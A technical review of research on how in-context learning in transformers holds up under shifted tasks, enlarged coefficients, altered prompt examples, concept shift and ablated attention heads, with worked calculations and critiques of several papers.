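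Ma and colleagues prove robustness by showing that the network comes to imitate the ideal learner for its training tasks. But that learner cannot give the right answer for tasks outside the cap that the training tasks come from, so the more closely a network imitates it on all prompts, the less it can generalize beyond the cap.

### The conflict with the span rule

Even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, so the span rule cannot explain these failures. The experiments of Kwon and colleagues, who proposed the rule, differ from these in several ways at once:

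| | Kwon and colleagues | Goddard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average training task | zero | 0.97v for a 15° cap |
| Length of task vectors | varies | always 1 |
| Model | linear layer in the theory, GPT-2-style in tests | GPT-2-style |
| Examples per prompt | unlimited in the theory, over 100 in tests | 49 |

Prompt length accounts for part of the conflict, because the span rule assumes long prompts and 49 examples is short for so narrow a cap. In a 15° cap, the tasks have a mean square of 0.945 along v and 0.006 along each of the other nine directions. With 49 examples per training prompt, the formula for the linear layer multiplies those nine components by 0.23, which gives an error of 0.59 on a task at right angles to v, even if the test prompt is long. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take training prompts of about 1,500 examples.

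This doesn't explain why the narrow softmax networks failed at the south pole. A linear layer of this form trained on a small cap around the north pole is just as accurate at the south pole. Reversing the task vector reverses every answer in the context, and the layer's prediction is linear in those answers, so the prediction reverses too and the size of the error stays the same.

Softmax attention alone doesn't explain the failure either, because the GPT-2-style model of Kwon and colleagues handled tasks at every angle between its two training subspaces. The most likely cause is that the average task in a cap is close to v rather than zero. A network can then use v as its first guess and learn only small corrections to it, and training doesn't require those corrections to work for tasks far from v. If the average were zero, the network would have no useful first guess and would have to infer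 the task from the examples.

The linear layer cannot take full advantage of such a starting point. Kwon and colleagues cite a proof that a single layer of linear attention cannot reach the lowest possible error when the average training task is not zero, but can if a small linear network is added after it. The layer is therefore robust at the south pole because of a limitation that larger networks do not share.

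There is some direct evidence that larger networks start from the centre. Goddard and colleagues trained one network on a 45° cap in the normal way and another on the same data with every input reduced to its component along v. The two had similar errors early in training, which suggests that the first network was also using only that component. It learned to use the other directions later.

Goddard and colleagues instead attribute the failures that Hill and colleagues found on orthogonal tasks to low task similarity, measured by the product w₁·w₂, which is zero for orthogonal tasks. But in Goddard and colleagues' own experiments, a network trained on a 120° cap solves a task at the south pole, even though the average training task is only 0.04v and so its similarity to that task is also close to zero. The span rule better explains why the results differ, since the training tasks of Hill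 and colleagues never varied along the test directions.

Training on two opposite caps, one around v and one around −v, would make the average task zero without changing E[wwᵀ], the matrix that determines the linear layer. If the network then solved tasks near the equator, the off-centre average would have been the problem with training on one cap. Neither paper reports this experiment. Its result is hard to predict because a softmax network could learn to tell from the first few examples which cap a task belongs to, and then specialize within that cap.

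## Enlarging the coefficients of the task

A task vector can also leave the training distribution by getting longer while keeping the same direction. Naim and Asher (2025), in *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions*, trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on coefficients up to ten times as large. For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 27. OLS would have made no error whatever the size of the coefficients, because two noiseless examples determine a line.

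### Lines and curves with one input

Each input is a single number x between −1 and 1. The rule is a + bx for degree 1, a + bx + cx² for degree 2, and so on up to degree 6. Each degree has its own 12-layer network. The coefficients make up the task vector, and the answers are linear in them, as in the polynomial experiments of Kwon and colleagues.

The test coefficients are uniformly distributed between −σ and σ. This is equivalent to drawing them from the training range and multiplying by σ, which makes the task vectors σ times as long without changing their directions. The inputs do not change, so every answer also becomes σ times as large.

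Naim and Asher use the test to separate two abilities. A network has in-distribution in-context learning (ICL₁) if it predicts well when the inputs and coefficients come from the training distribution. Distribution-independent in-context learning (ICL₂) requires a procedure that works for inputs and coefficients from any distribution, as OLS does. They conclude that their networks have ICL₁ but not ICL₂.

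The mean square of a + bx is σ²/3 + σ²/9 = 4σ²/9, which converts the degree-1 errors into normalised ones:

| σ | Mean squared error | Mean square of answers | Normalised error | Normalised error in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4 | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 11 | 39% | 37% |
| 10 | 27.06 | 44 | 61% | 65% |

The last two columns differ slightly because the paper divides by the answers for the few hundred lines in its test, not by the theoretical average.

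Naim and Asher compared the network with OLS and with kernel ridge regression, which fits curves by measuring how similar the inputs are. Both methods' predictions are proportional to the answers in the context, so their normalised error is the same at every σ. If the transformer worked like either method, its error in the last two columns would be constant.

### Whether the error falls off a cliff

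Doubling the coefficients multiplies the squared error by about 4,400, but the error is still only 2 per cent of the mean square of the answers. This normalised error then rises by 10 to 13 percentage points for each unit of σ up to 5, and more slowly after that. Naim and Asher call the loss of accuracy a cliff, which fits the ratio, but the normalised error is closer to a steep slope. Even at σ = 10, the network does somewhat better than always predicting zero.

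The higher degrees show how much the ratio depends on the starting point. These are the paper's normalised errors:

| Degree | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

From the first column to the last, the error grows about 32,000-fold for degree 1 and 270-fold for degree 6. The two networks end up almost equally inaccurate because the degree-6 network's error was already much larger in the first column.

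### Boundary values

In an earlier paper, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained a network on lines with inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, so the largest possible answer in training was 5·5 + 5 = 30 and the smallest was −30. On the line 9x, the network's predictions followed the line until they reached about 30 or −30, then went flat. For inputs still further from zero, the predictions became erratic but stayed between these two limits, which Naim and colleagues call boundary values. They propose that a network memorizes the largest and smallest answers from training and never predicts beyond them.

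This proposal is easy to check against the degree-1 errors above. The largest possible training answer there is 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose a method ran OLS perfectly but replaced every prediction above 2 by 2, and every prediction below −2 by −2. Its expected error follows from the distribution of a + bx:

| σ | Network's error | Error of OLS cut off at ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
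| 5 | 4.29 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 26 |

The cut-off alone would produce most of the loss. But the match is only between averages, so it doesn't prove that the network computes the right answer and then trims it. The match is also worse at higher degrees. For degree 6, the largest possible training answer is 7, and a cut-off there would give a normalised error of roughly a quarter at σ = 10, compared with the observed 0.60. However, an answer near 7 requires all seven coefficients and the input to be close to 1, which practically never happens in training. The effective limit seems to be closer to the largest answers that appeared in training in appreciable numbers.

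There is some evidence that occasional large answers in training help a network handle larger coefficients. Naim and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on inputs and coefficients from the standard normal distribution, which has no upper limit. When they tripled the spread of the coefficients, the network's error was 1.6 per cent of the error from always predicting zero, compared with 15 per cent for the network trained on values from −1 to 1. When they increased the spread tenfold, the figures were 37 per cent and 65 per cent. The boundary values were about ±13.7 for this network and about ±12 for a smaller, six-layer one.

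Even so, a very crude method, averaging the answers of the three examples nearest the query, overtook the normal-trained network. With the coefficients enlarged tenfold, its error was 4, while the transformer's was 73.5. The crude method is far less accurate on familiar tasks, but it takes its answers from the prompt, so their size doesn't affect it.

### Training on a wider range

Widening the training range moves the limits outwards, at a price. In these degree-1 runs, Naim and Asher widened the range of inputs and coefficients together, but tested every network on inputs between −1 and 1:

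| Training range | Error at σ = 1 | Error at σ = 10 | Mean square of training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 27 | 0.44 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 78 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 1,144 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,093 | 11 million |

All four networks are precise on the scale of their own training data. As the last column shows, each error in the σ = 1 column is between 0.002 and 0.02 per cent of the mean square of the answers the network was trained on. Training minimizes absolute squared error, so a network whose answers run into the thousands is barely penalized for being wrong by 47 on an answer that should be near 1. This suggests a simpler explanation than that of Naim and colleagues, who describe the results as a dilemma in which a network can be precise or general but not both. An objective that measured each error relative to the size of the prompt's answers might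 ease the trade-off.

Naim and Asher do not count the failure at the widest range as a limit of the architecture, because the targets there are so large.

### A ceiling from the last layer

Naim and Asher propose that layer normalisation causes the boundary values. Most transformers apply this step to the final list of numbers just before the readout. It subtracts the list's mean from every entry and divides the result by the list's standard deviation, which removes the overall size of the numbers and keeps only their pattern. For example, (1, 1, 3, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and (10, 10, 30, 30) has mean 20 and standard deviation 10, so both become (−1, −1, 1, 1).

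A normalised list of d entries has a Euclidean length of at most √d, which is 16 in a network of width 256. The network then multiplies each entry by a trained scale γ and adds a trained offset. The scale, the offset and the readout's weights are all fixed after training, so the scaled list also has a maximum length and the prediction cannot exceed some number B, whatever the prompt contains. Naim and Asher prove this for layer normalisation and for RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean.

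Every polynomial except a constant grows without limit, so no such network can have ICL₂ on the whole number line. The proof is sound but explains little about the measured losses. It gives no value for B, which depends on training, and the same design can produce much larger predictions when trained on wider ranges. A limit also explains the shortfall at σ = 2 only if it lies near the training range.

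Naim and Asher tested this explanation by removing the final normalisation step. When they removed it from a trained network, the error rose to 434 even at σ = 1, because the readout had learned to work with normalised lists. Training a new network without the step was more informative. Nothing limited this network's output, but its errors were similar to the original's, at 0.025 for σ = 2, 5.1 for σ = 5 and 36 for σ = 10.

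Changing γ was no better. Doubling it in a trained network lowered the error at σ = 10 from 27 to 17 but raised it at σ = 1 to 0.73, which is worse than always predicting zero. Making all predictions larger regardless of the prompt would have this effect. A network trained with γ fixed at 2 was as accurate as the original at σ = 1 and had an error of 39 at σ = 10.

They also multiplied all the answers in a prompt by a factor α and measured how much the predictions grew. OLS predictions grow by exactly α. The transformers' predictions grew by well under α as α increased, both with and without final normalisation. Multiplying the answers by α is the same as multiplying the coefficients by α, so this test examines the earlier shift more closely, and it shows that the predictions are too small on average. The predictions of the single layer of linear attention that Zhang and colleagues analysed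 would grow by exactly α.

### Attention on too few examples

The second proposed mechanism lies in the attention layers. Softmax turns the scores z of the n available positions into shares

a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_r),

so what matters is the differences between scores. If the highest score leads every other by at least Δ, its share is at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)), which approaches 1 quickly as Δ grows. To measure how many positions really contribute, Naim and Asher compute the effective context size,

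ECS = 1 / Σ a_j².

With four equal shares of 1/4, the sum of squares is 1/4 and the effective size is 4. If one position has the whole share, the effective size is 1.

Suppose four examples have the scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The shares are about 0.48, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17, and the effective size is 3.1. Each score is the product of a list of numbers computed from the query and another computed from the example, so tripling the query could triple the scores to 3, 0, 0 and 0. The first share then rises to 0.87 and the effective size falls to 1.3. The layer's output now depends almost entirely on one example, which is not enough to determine a line.

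In the degree-1 network, the average effective size in the first layer fell to about 1.8 when the queries ranged from −9 to 9. Only the queries changed in that measurement, while the context stayed as in training, so it doesn't directly show how attention behaves when the coefficients grow. It also concerns the first layer, whereas in the earlier paper Naim and colleagues looked at one head in the last layer and found the shares spread almost evenly over the examples.

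A calculation for a single attention layer supports the account for distant queries. As the query x grows, the layer's output approaches x·a + b, where a depends on the network's parameters and the prompt length, and the examples affect only b. For large x the first term dominates. The final normalisation removes that term's size but keeps its direction, so the prediction settles at one constant for large positive queries and another for large negative ones, which explains why predictions are flat far from the training inputs. In one set of degree-1 networks the constants were −0.39 and 0.15, far inside the training range of ±2. They are therefore not the same limits as the ±30 in the earlier paper, although both papers call them boundary values.

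If concentrated attention caused the loss under larger coefficients, spreading it out should help. Naim and Asher divided the scores of the finished network by a temperature T, and also trained new networks with other forms of attention. The errors for degree 1 were:

| Attention | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27 |
| Finished network, T = 2 | 0.0002 | 0.64 | 30 |
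| Finished network, T = 20 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 37 |
| Trained with a raised temperature | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30 |
| Trained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 30 |
| Trained with sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.68 | 33 |
| Trained with CosFormer attention | 0.000007 | 0.77 | 38 |

Sparsemax can give a position an attention weight of exactly zero, and CosFormer replaces softmax with a different way of comparing positions. None of these changes helped appreciably. This is consistent with the temperature correction of Demir and Doğan, which addresses changes in the inputs. Their formula for the best temperature doesn't depend on the size of the coefficients when the answers are noiseless.

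### Failure without either component

In an appendix, Naim and Asher report training a network without attention or final normalisation. It combines the examples only by averaging, like the simpler design that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested. Its error was 0.00007 at σ = 1, 0.26 at σ = 2 and 42 at σ = 10, which is close to the error of 44 from always predicting zero. Neither proposed mechanism can operate in this network, yet it did worse than the transformer.

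A second network in the same appendix kept its relative accuracy. In this hybrid, a transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 features, to which the designers add a constant. Ridge regression then fits the answers to these 17 features by formula. The error was 0.0007 at σ = 1 and 0.08 at σ = 10, about 0.2 per cent of the answers' mean square in both cases. The answers enter only through the formula, so the predictions grow in proportion to them. However, the hybrid's error at σ = 1 is almost 80 times that of the plain transformer, and the designers have to know in advance which fitting rule suits the task.

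Rescaling each prompt is a simpler way to get the same property. Naim and Asher divided the answers in every prompt by their typical size, then multiplied the prediction by that size. This helped when the coefficients were far larger than in training, but it raised the error at σ = 1 to 0.10, or 22 per cent after normalisation. They infer that answers of unfamiliar size cannot be the whole explanation. This is doubtful, because after exact rescaling a prompt with large coefficients is identical to one with small coefficients, so the normalised error has to be the same at every σ. The remaining loss of accuracy comes from the rescaling itself, perhaps because a handful of answers gives a poor estimate of their typical size.

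A short workshop version of the work, by Naim, Bolte and Asher, attributed the failure to "inherent architectural limitations". That fits extreme cases, where final normalisation provably imposes a ceiling and the analysis of distant queries is plausible. For coefficients two to ten times the training size, the evidence favours a simpler explanation. Training determines how a network responds to answers of the sizes in the training data, but nothing in the usual objective or the tested designs makes that response extend proportionally to larger answers. This explains why every trained variant failed, why a wider training range helps, and why the one design with built-in proportionality succeeded.

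Inputs can also fall outside the training range without being larger in magnitude. Naim and Asher trained another network on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, and its accuracy again dropped sharply.

### Training on constants and slopes separately

One attempted remedy is relevant to the span rule of Kwon and colleagues, under which a network trained on separate subspaces should handle any task in their span. Naim and Asher trained a network on constants (b = 0) and on lines through the origin (a = 0), but never on lines with both coefficients nonzero. The two kinds together span all lines, but the network's error on lines with coefficients between −1 and 1 was 0.11, a quarter of the mean square of the answers. Finding the constant exactly and ignoring the slope would also give an error of about 0.11 (1/9), though the match may be a coincidence.

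Adding tasks at several intermediate angles reduced the error to 0.01, still about a thousand times the error after ordinary training. Kwon and colleagues had reported low errors on mixtures after training on separate polynomials, so the outcome evidently depends on details of the set-up. Here the network may have learned to identify a task's subspace and ignore the other subspace, which would leave it only one coefficient to fit.

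### Ten inputs and random networks

The last experiment is closer to practice because it imitates part of the training data for TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing entries in tables from the other rows. TabPFN is trained on artificial data, some of which comes from randomly generated neural networks. For each prompt, Naim and Asher similarly generated a small network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and no constant terms. They used it to compute the outputs for up to 100 example inputs with values between −1 and 1. The transformer had to predict the network's output for a new input.

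| Test | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.23 |
| Answers ten times as large | 0.79 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.77 |

The starting error of 0.23 was already substantial, so the increase of about 3.4-fold was not an abrupt collapse. But the transformer lost most of its remaining accuracy, and for inputs more than three times the training size it was hardly better than always predicting zero.

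The two shifts overlap, because tripling the inputs also triples the answers. This happens in any network without constant terms whose hidden units, like these, pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Even so, tripling the inputs did about as much damage as enlarging the answers alone tenfold, which agrees with the finding of Garg and colleagues that rescaling inputs hurts more than rescaling tasks.

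Naim and Asher also fixed 20 contexts of 40 examples each and moved the query outwards along each of the ten axes. The predictions levelled off at values that depended on the axis and on whether the query moved in the positive or negative direction. The correct answers of such a random network, however, keep growing in proportion to the distance.

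## Altering the examples inside the prompt

In every test so far, the examples and the query followed the same rule, so a good enough method could answer the query from the examples. An altered example no longer follows that rule. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) looked for the most harmful alterations in linear regression. They proved that an attacker can make a single layer of linear attention produce any prediction by altering one example.

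### One changed answer

The layer predicts ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ A x_query), and A stays fixed after training. If an attacker adds δ to the answer of example j, only one term of the sum changes, and the prediction moves by

δ · (x_jᵀ A x_query) / M.

Doubling δ doubles the change in the prediction, so the error has no upper limit unless δ is limited. The attacker can solve for the δ that produces a particular prediction unless x_jᵀ A x_query is zero. The attacker can also change the example's input instead of its answer, provided the answer isn't zero. The proof covers every stage of training as well as the finished layer.

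The alterations that Anwar and colleagues call "very minimal" are few but large. With twenty dimensions and forty examples in training and testing, A is about 0.66 times the identity matrix, and a typical answer is about 4.5. To move the prediction by about 4.5, a typical example's answer has to change by about 61, or 14 times the size of a typical answer. Changing the input is more efficient, since an input that points in the same direction as the query and is three times the usual length has about the same effect.

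### One outlier in least squares

OLS is also vulnerable to a changed answer. Suppose there is one coefficient to find, and four examples all have the input 1 and the answer 2. Here OLS averages the answers and gets 2. If one answer changes to 42, the average rises to 12, while the median stays at 2.

In the twenty-dimensional setting, adding 1 to one of forty answers typically moves the OLS prediction by 0.16 and the linear layer's prediction by 0.07. OLS is more sensitive, so vulnerability to a wrong answer does not indicate a defect specific to transformers.

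If an attacker makes one input vector longer without changing its answer, the linear layer's prediction can grow without limit. OLS instead estimates that the coefficient along that input is close to zero. This distorts the other coefficients too, but if the remaining 39 examples are typical, OLS's prediction can move by only about three times the size of a typical answer.

### Attacks on larger networks

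No formula gives the harmful examples for GPT-2-style models, so Anwar and colleagues searched for them by gradient descent. They picked some of the forty examples at random, set the part under attack to zero, and adjusted it in 100 steps to bring the network's prediction closer to a target. In the main tests, the target was the answer for a task vector at right angles to the true one. The search requires access to the network's parameters and the query.

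Changing a single input usually brought an eight-layer network's output very close to the target, while attacks on answers generally had to change several examples. OLS showed the same pattern under a similar search. A possible reason, based on the linear formula, is that an attacker can adjust twenty numbers in an input but only one in an answer.

Longer contexts helped when the number of altered examples stayed the same, but made almost no difference when their share stayed the same. The linear layer would behave similarly, because each example's influence is proportional to 1/M.

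Attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers that were trained from different random starting parameters. Transfer worsened as the networks got larger, even when the architecture and training recipe were identical. Attacks computed from the linear formula increased the errors of GPT-2-style models but didn't produce the intended predictions.

Predictions from OLS and the transformers also diverged on altered prompts, more so when the target was further from the true answer. With altered inputs, the gap was larger for attacks designed against a transformer than for attacks designed against OLS. Anwar and colleagues infer that transformers probably have weaknesses that OLS lacks. However, the searches used different step sizes and numbers of steps, so the attacks on transformers may have involved larger changes.

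The failures to carry over are good evidence that these networks respond differently to extreme prompts, which is expected if the training objective does not determine those responses. They are weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the networks learned different algorithms or different versions of the same one.

### Training against altered examples

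An altered context often still determines the right answer. Suppose an attacker changes k of forty noiseless examples in twenty dimensions. The true task vector still fits the 40 − k unaltered examples exactly. Any other vector fits at most 19 of those, because twenty ordinary random inputs don't all lie in the same 19-dimensional subspace. Even if it also fits every altered example, it fits at most 19 + k in total. The true vector therefore fits the most examples whenever 40 − k is greater than 19 + k, which holds for up to ten alterations.

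Finding that vector by checking every subset of examples would take far too long, and efficient methods for robust regression are fairly recent. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn such a method through adversarial training. At each training step, they ran a five-step attack on the current network and trained it to answer the altered prompt correctly. They trained some networks this way from the start for 500,000 steps, and others for 100,000 steps after ordinary training.

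Both schedules improved robustness by similar amounts, so the one that needs less compute is enough. Networks trained with three altered examples also became much more robust to seven, especially when the inputs were altered. Training against changed inputs gave only modest protection against changed answers, and vice versa. Accuracy on unaltered prompts fell moderately after training against changed answers and very little after training against changed inputs.

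The test attacks ran for 100 steps, which made them stronger than those used in training, but they were the same kind of attack. A different search might find alterations that still work.

### A query that follows a different rule

The examples can also mislead a model without an attacker. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (NeurIPS 2025) studied concept shift, where the examples in a prompt follow one linear rule, w, but the correct answer to the query follows another, w̃. This might happen if a user supplied last year's records and asked about this year.

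To see when more examples help, compare the two extremes. With no examples, a sensible learner predicts zero. If the inputs are standard normal, its mean squared error is the squared length of w̃. With unlimited examples it learns w perfectly, and its error is the squared length of w − w̃. The second error is smaller only if

w·w̃ > ½ |w|²,

that is, if the projection of w̃ onto w is more than half as long as w. When the two vectors have the same length, the threshold is an angle of 60°:

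| Angle between the rules | Normalised error, no examples | Normalised error, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 1 | 0.03 |
| 30° | 1 | 0.27 |
| 60° | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 1 | 2 |

If the rule keeps its direction but its coefficients shrink, the threshold is half their original size. At three quarters of the original size, the error with unlimited examples is 0.11 times the mean square of the correct answers. At a quarter, it is 9 times the mean square, because every prediction is four times too large.

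Nguyen and colleagues derived the error between these extremes for ridge regression, in the limit of many dimensions and examples. With equal variance in all directions and the penalty tuned for unshifted data, the error moves steadily from one extreme to the other as examples accumulate. Noise affects how fast the error moves but not the threshold. With equal variance, a slight mismatch therefore limits how much extra examples can help but doesn't make them harmful.

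When the input directions have unequal variances, an intermediate number of examples can give the lowest error. Low-variance directions contribute little to the answers, so a learner needs more examples to estimate their coefficients. If the rule changed only in those directions, the learner gets mostly still-valid coefficients from the early examples and outdated ones from the later examples, so the error falls and then rises. If the rule changed strongly, and only in the high-variance directions, the error rises first and then partly falls.

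To test the theory, Nguyen and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on about a million noisy regression tasks in 32 dimensions. They then gave it up to about 48 examples from one rule and scored it against another. Its errors closely matched the theory both when the coefficients shrank and when they rotated. Past the threshold, the error grew as the context got longer.

Most of this loss is not specific to transformers, because ridge regression fails in the same way and the prompt contains no sign that the query follows a different rule. However, in one further test, networks trained on inputs with equal variances and tested on inputs with unequal variances had higher error peaks than ridge regression when the rule also changed. Networks trained on the unequal variances did not have these higher peaks. They behaved as if they had first rescaled the inputs to equal variance, which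 spread the effect of the changed rule over all directions.

### A bound that improves with capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, claim that larger models tolerate larger shifts. Their theorem concerns a task shift, in which the examples and the query still follow the same rule. It allows any distribution of task vectors within a distance ρ of the expected one, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions whose variance is the same in every direction,

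distance² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + d(σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation in each direction. In twenty dimensions, ρ = 1 allows the mean of standard normal tasks to move by 1, or their standard deviation to rise from 1 to about 1.22. Unlike the chi-squared divergence that Ma and colleagues used, this distance stays finite when tasks leave the region covered in training.

For a layer of linear attention, the stated bound on the worst average error is

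L + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. L is the error without a shift, N is the number of examples, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m is the size of each attention head, the list of numbers that a head uses to compare positions. Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that the largest tolerable ρ grows as √m, and that keeping the error constant requires extra examples in proportion to ρ².

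The derivation does not establish the role of m. It first identifies the trained layer with ridge regression, whose predictions don't depend on m, and the calculated sensitivity of those predictions to the task vector doesn't contain m. The proof then introduces the factor √(d/m) as a scaling assumption. If two models of different sizes both perform the same ridge regression, they make the same predictions and have the same errors under any shift.

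The starting point is also doubtful, because a single linear layer applies the same matrix to every prompt and so can't perform ridge regression in general.

Even if the bound is correct, the two scaling laws do not follow from it. The last term doesn't contain m, so for a fixed number of examples it limits the ρ that the bound can guarantee, however large the model. With C₂ = ½, as in the paper, 100 examples and a tolerated increase of 0.1, the guarantee holds only up to ρ ≈ 1.4. To keep this term constant as ρ grows, the number of examples must grow as ρ⁴, not ρ². The paper's derivations were also checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but that check can't justify their assumptions.

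In the main synthetic experiment, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. To check the bound directly, however, Zhang, Zhang and Liu varied m while simulating the errors with ridge regression, which has no attention heads.

They also tested 21 language models with up to seven billion parameters by reversing some of the labels in the examples. The score was the largest share of reversed labels at which accuracy stayed above 70 per cent. On a task of sorting text into safe and unsafe, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored as follows:

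| Parameters | Head size | Layers | Score, 4 examples | Score, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The second model has twice the head size of the first, so it should score 41 per cent higher under the √m law. The actual increases were 8 and 16 per cent. With eight examples, the largest model did only slightly better than the smallest. In two other families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, the largest model listed scored lower than a smaller one.

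A model can also score higher by ignoring its examples. If half the labels are reversed at random, the examples no longer indicate which label belongs to which class, so accuracy above 70 per cent must come from the model's earlier training. Zhang, Zhang and Liu recognize this problem in a second task, on sentiment, but it may also affect scores of 0.5 and above on the safety task. They describe the language-model results as a qualitative stress test, and reversing labels is a different shift from the one in the theorem.

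The theory therefore does little to support the title, and the experiments support it only partly. Other regression results don't provide the missing support. Anwar and colleagues found that adding layers did not consistently improve robustness, and Garg and colleagues saw no clear trend with model size on rescaled inputs.

### Robustness that carries over to new tasks

The theory on adversarial pretraining is stronger for a classification problem in which the examples are clean and an attacker alters the query. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) considers two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around centres on opposite sides of the origin. Each task rotates both distributions at random, so the network has to infer their orientation from the examples. The attacker can move the query by a limited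 distance, shorter than the distance from the origin to either centre.

Without an attacker, the best classifier weights the directions by Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the centre of one cloud and Σ its covariance. It relies heavily on directions with little variance, which are reliable until someone tampers with them. Under attack, the best weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ increases with the attacker's reach. Suppose μ = (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. If the attacker can move the query by a distance of 1, the best classifier gives it only about 4 times the weight.

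Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep linear transformer, trained on attacked queries from many tasks, approaches the lowest possible error under attack on new tasks as well, without further adversarial training. It needs at least as many layers as there are different variances that matter to the classification. A transformer with ordinary training cannot reach the same robustness, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

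Depth may also matter when the examples are all true but mislead because they resemble the query and have the opposite label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such contexts in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* and, according to Kumano, found deeper transformers more robust to them.

In Kumano's setting, adversarial pretraining can lower accuracy on unaltered queries even with unlimited data. It also increases the number of examples the network needs to get within a given distance of the best possible error.

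## Removing a few directions from the network's own parameters

Other researchers keep the prompts unchanged and delete parts of the network. A "weight subspace" here is a small part of the parameters on which in-context learning depends. In language models, deleting 1 to 5 per cent of the attention heads can destroy most of the ability to learn from examples if that ability depends on those heads. By contrast, compression can delete more than half of the parameters with little harm.

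### Heads that copy and heads that carry the task

Attention heads are the units of a transformer layer that move information between positions in the prompt. Llama2-7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Each head has one matrix, W, that scores every earlier position against the current one:

score = xᵀ W x′,

where x is the list of activations at the current position and x′ the list at the earlier one. A second matrix determines what the head copies from the high-scoring positions.

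Some heads continue patterns that have already occurred in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by this behaviour: after the sequence A B … A, it makes B more probable. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, give the example of a text that contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again. Two heads in different layers produce the continuation:

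1. At "cars", a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds a record of the word before, "vintage".
2. At the second "vintage", the induction head gives its highest score to the position whose record matches the current word, which is "cars".
3. The induction head copies "cars" from that position and so raises its probability as the next word.

The procedure is the same for any two tokens, so it also works on random strings that never occurred in training.

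Function-vector heads carry a compact summary of the task instead of a particular word. To find these heads, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrated one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, so the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average. They selected the heads that did most to restore the correct answer.

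In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the function vector is the sum of the average outputs of ten heads chosen from 448. Adding it to the activations about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy from 39 to 91 per cent on shuffled prompts and from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent on prompts with no examples. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer when it had ten correct examples.

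### The subspace between two heads

An induction head can find the right position only if its scoring matrix responds to the directions in which the previous-token head adds its record. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tracked these directions in a two-layer transformer as it learned to copy repeated stretches of 10 to 19 tokens. Around step 2,000, the directions used by the two layers suddenly aligned and the error dropped. The network could then copy stretches of 25 tokens from a different distribution. Networks trained on fewer than about 740 distinct stretches did not generalize well within 20,000 steps, much as the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues failed on new tasks after training on too few tasks.

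Song and colleagues then looked for such a subspace in ten pretrained language models, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B. They stacked the scoring matrices of a few induction heads and used the singular value decomposition to find the directions these matrices amplify most. They kept the top 50 of 768 directions in GPT-2 and about 5 per cent in the other models, and called their span the bridge subspace. If P projects onto this subspace, replacing W with W(I − P) makes a head's scores depend only on the part of x′ outside the subspace, and replacing W with WP makes them depend only on the part inside.

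They edited the quarter of all heads that scored highest as induction heads, then had the models continue random strings that had already appeared twice in the prompt. Removing the bridge subspace greatly reduced accuracy, while keeping only that subspace reduced it mildly. The paper reports the accuracies only in plots.

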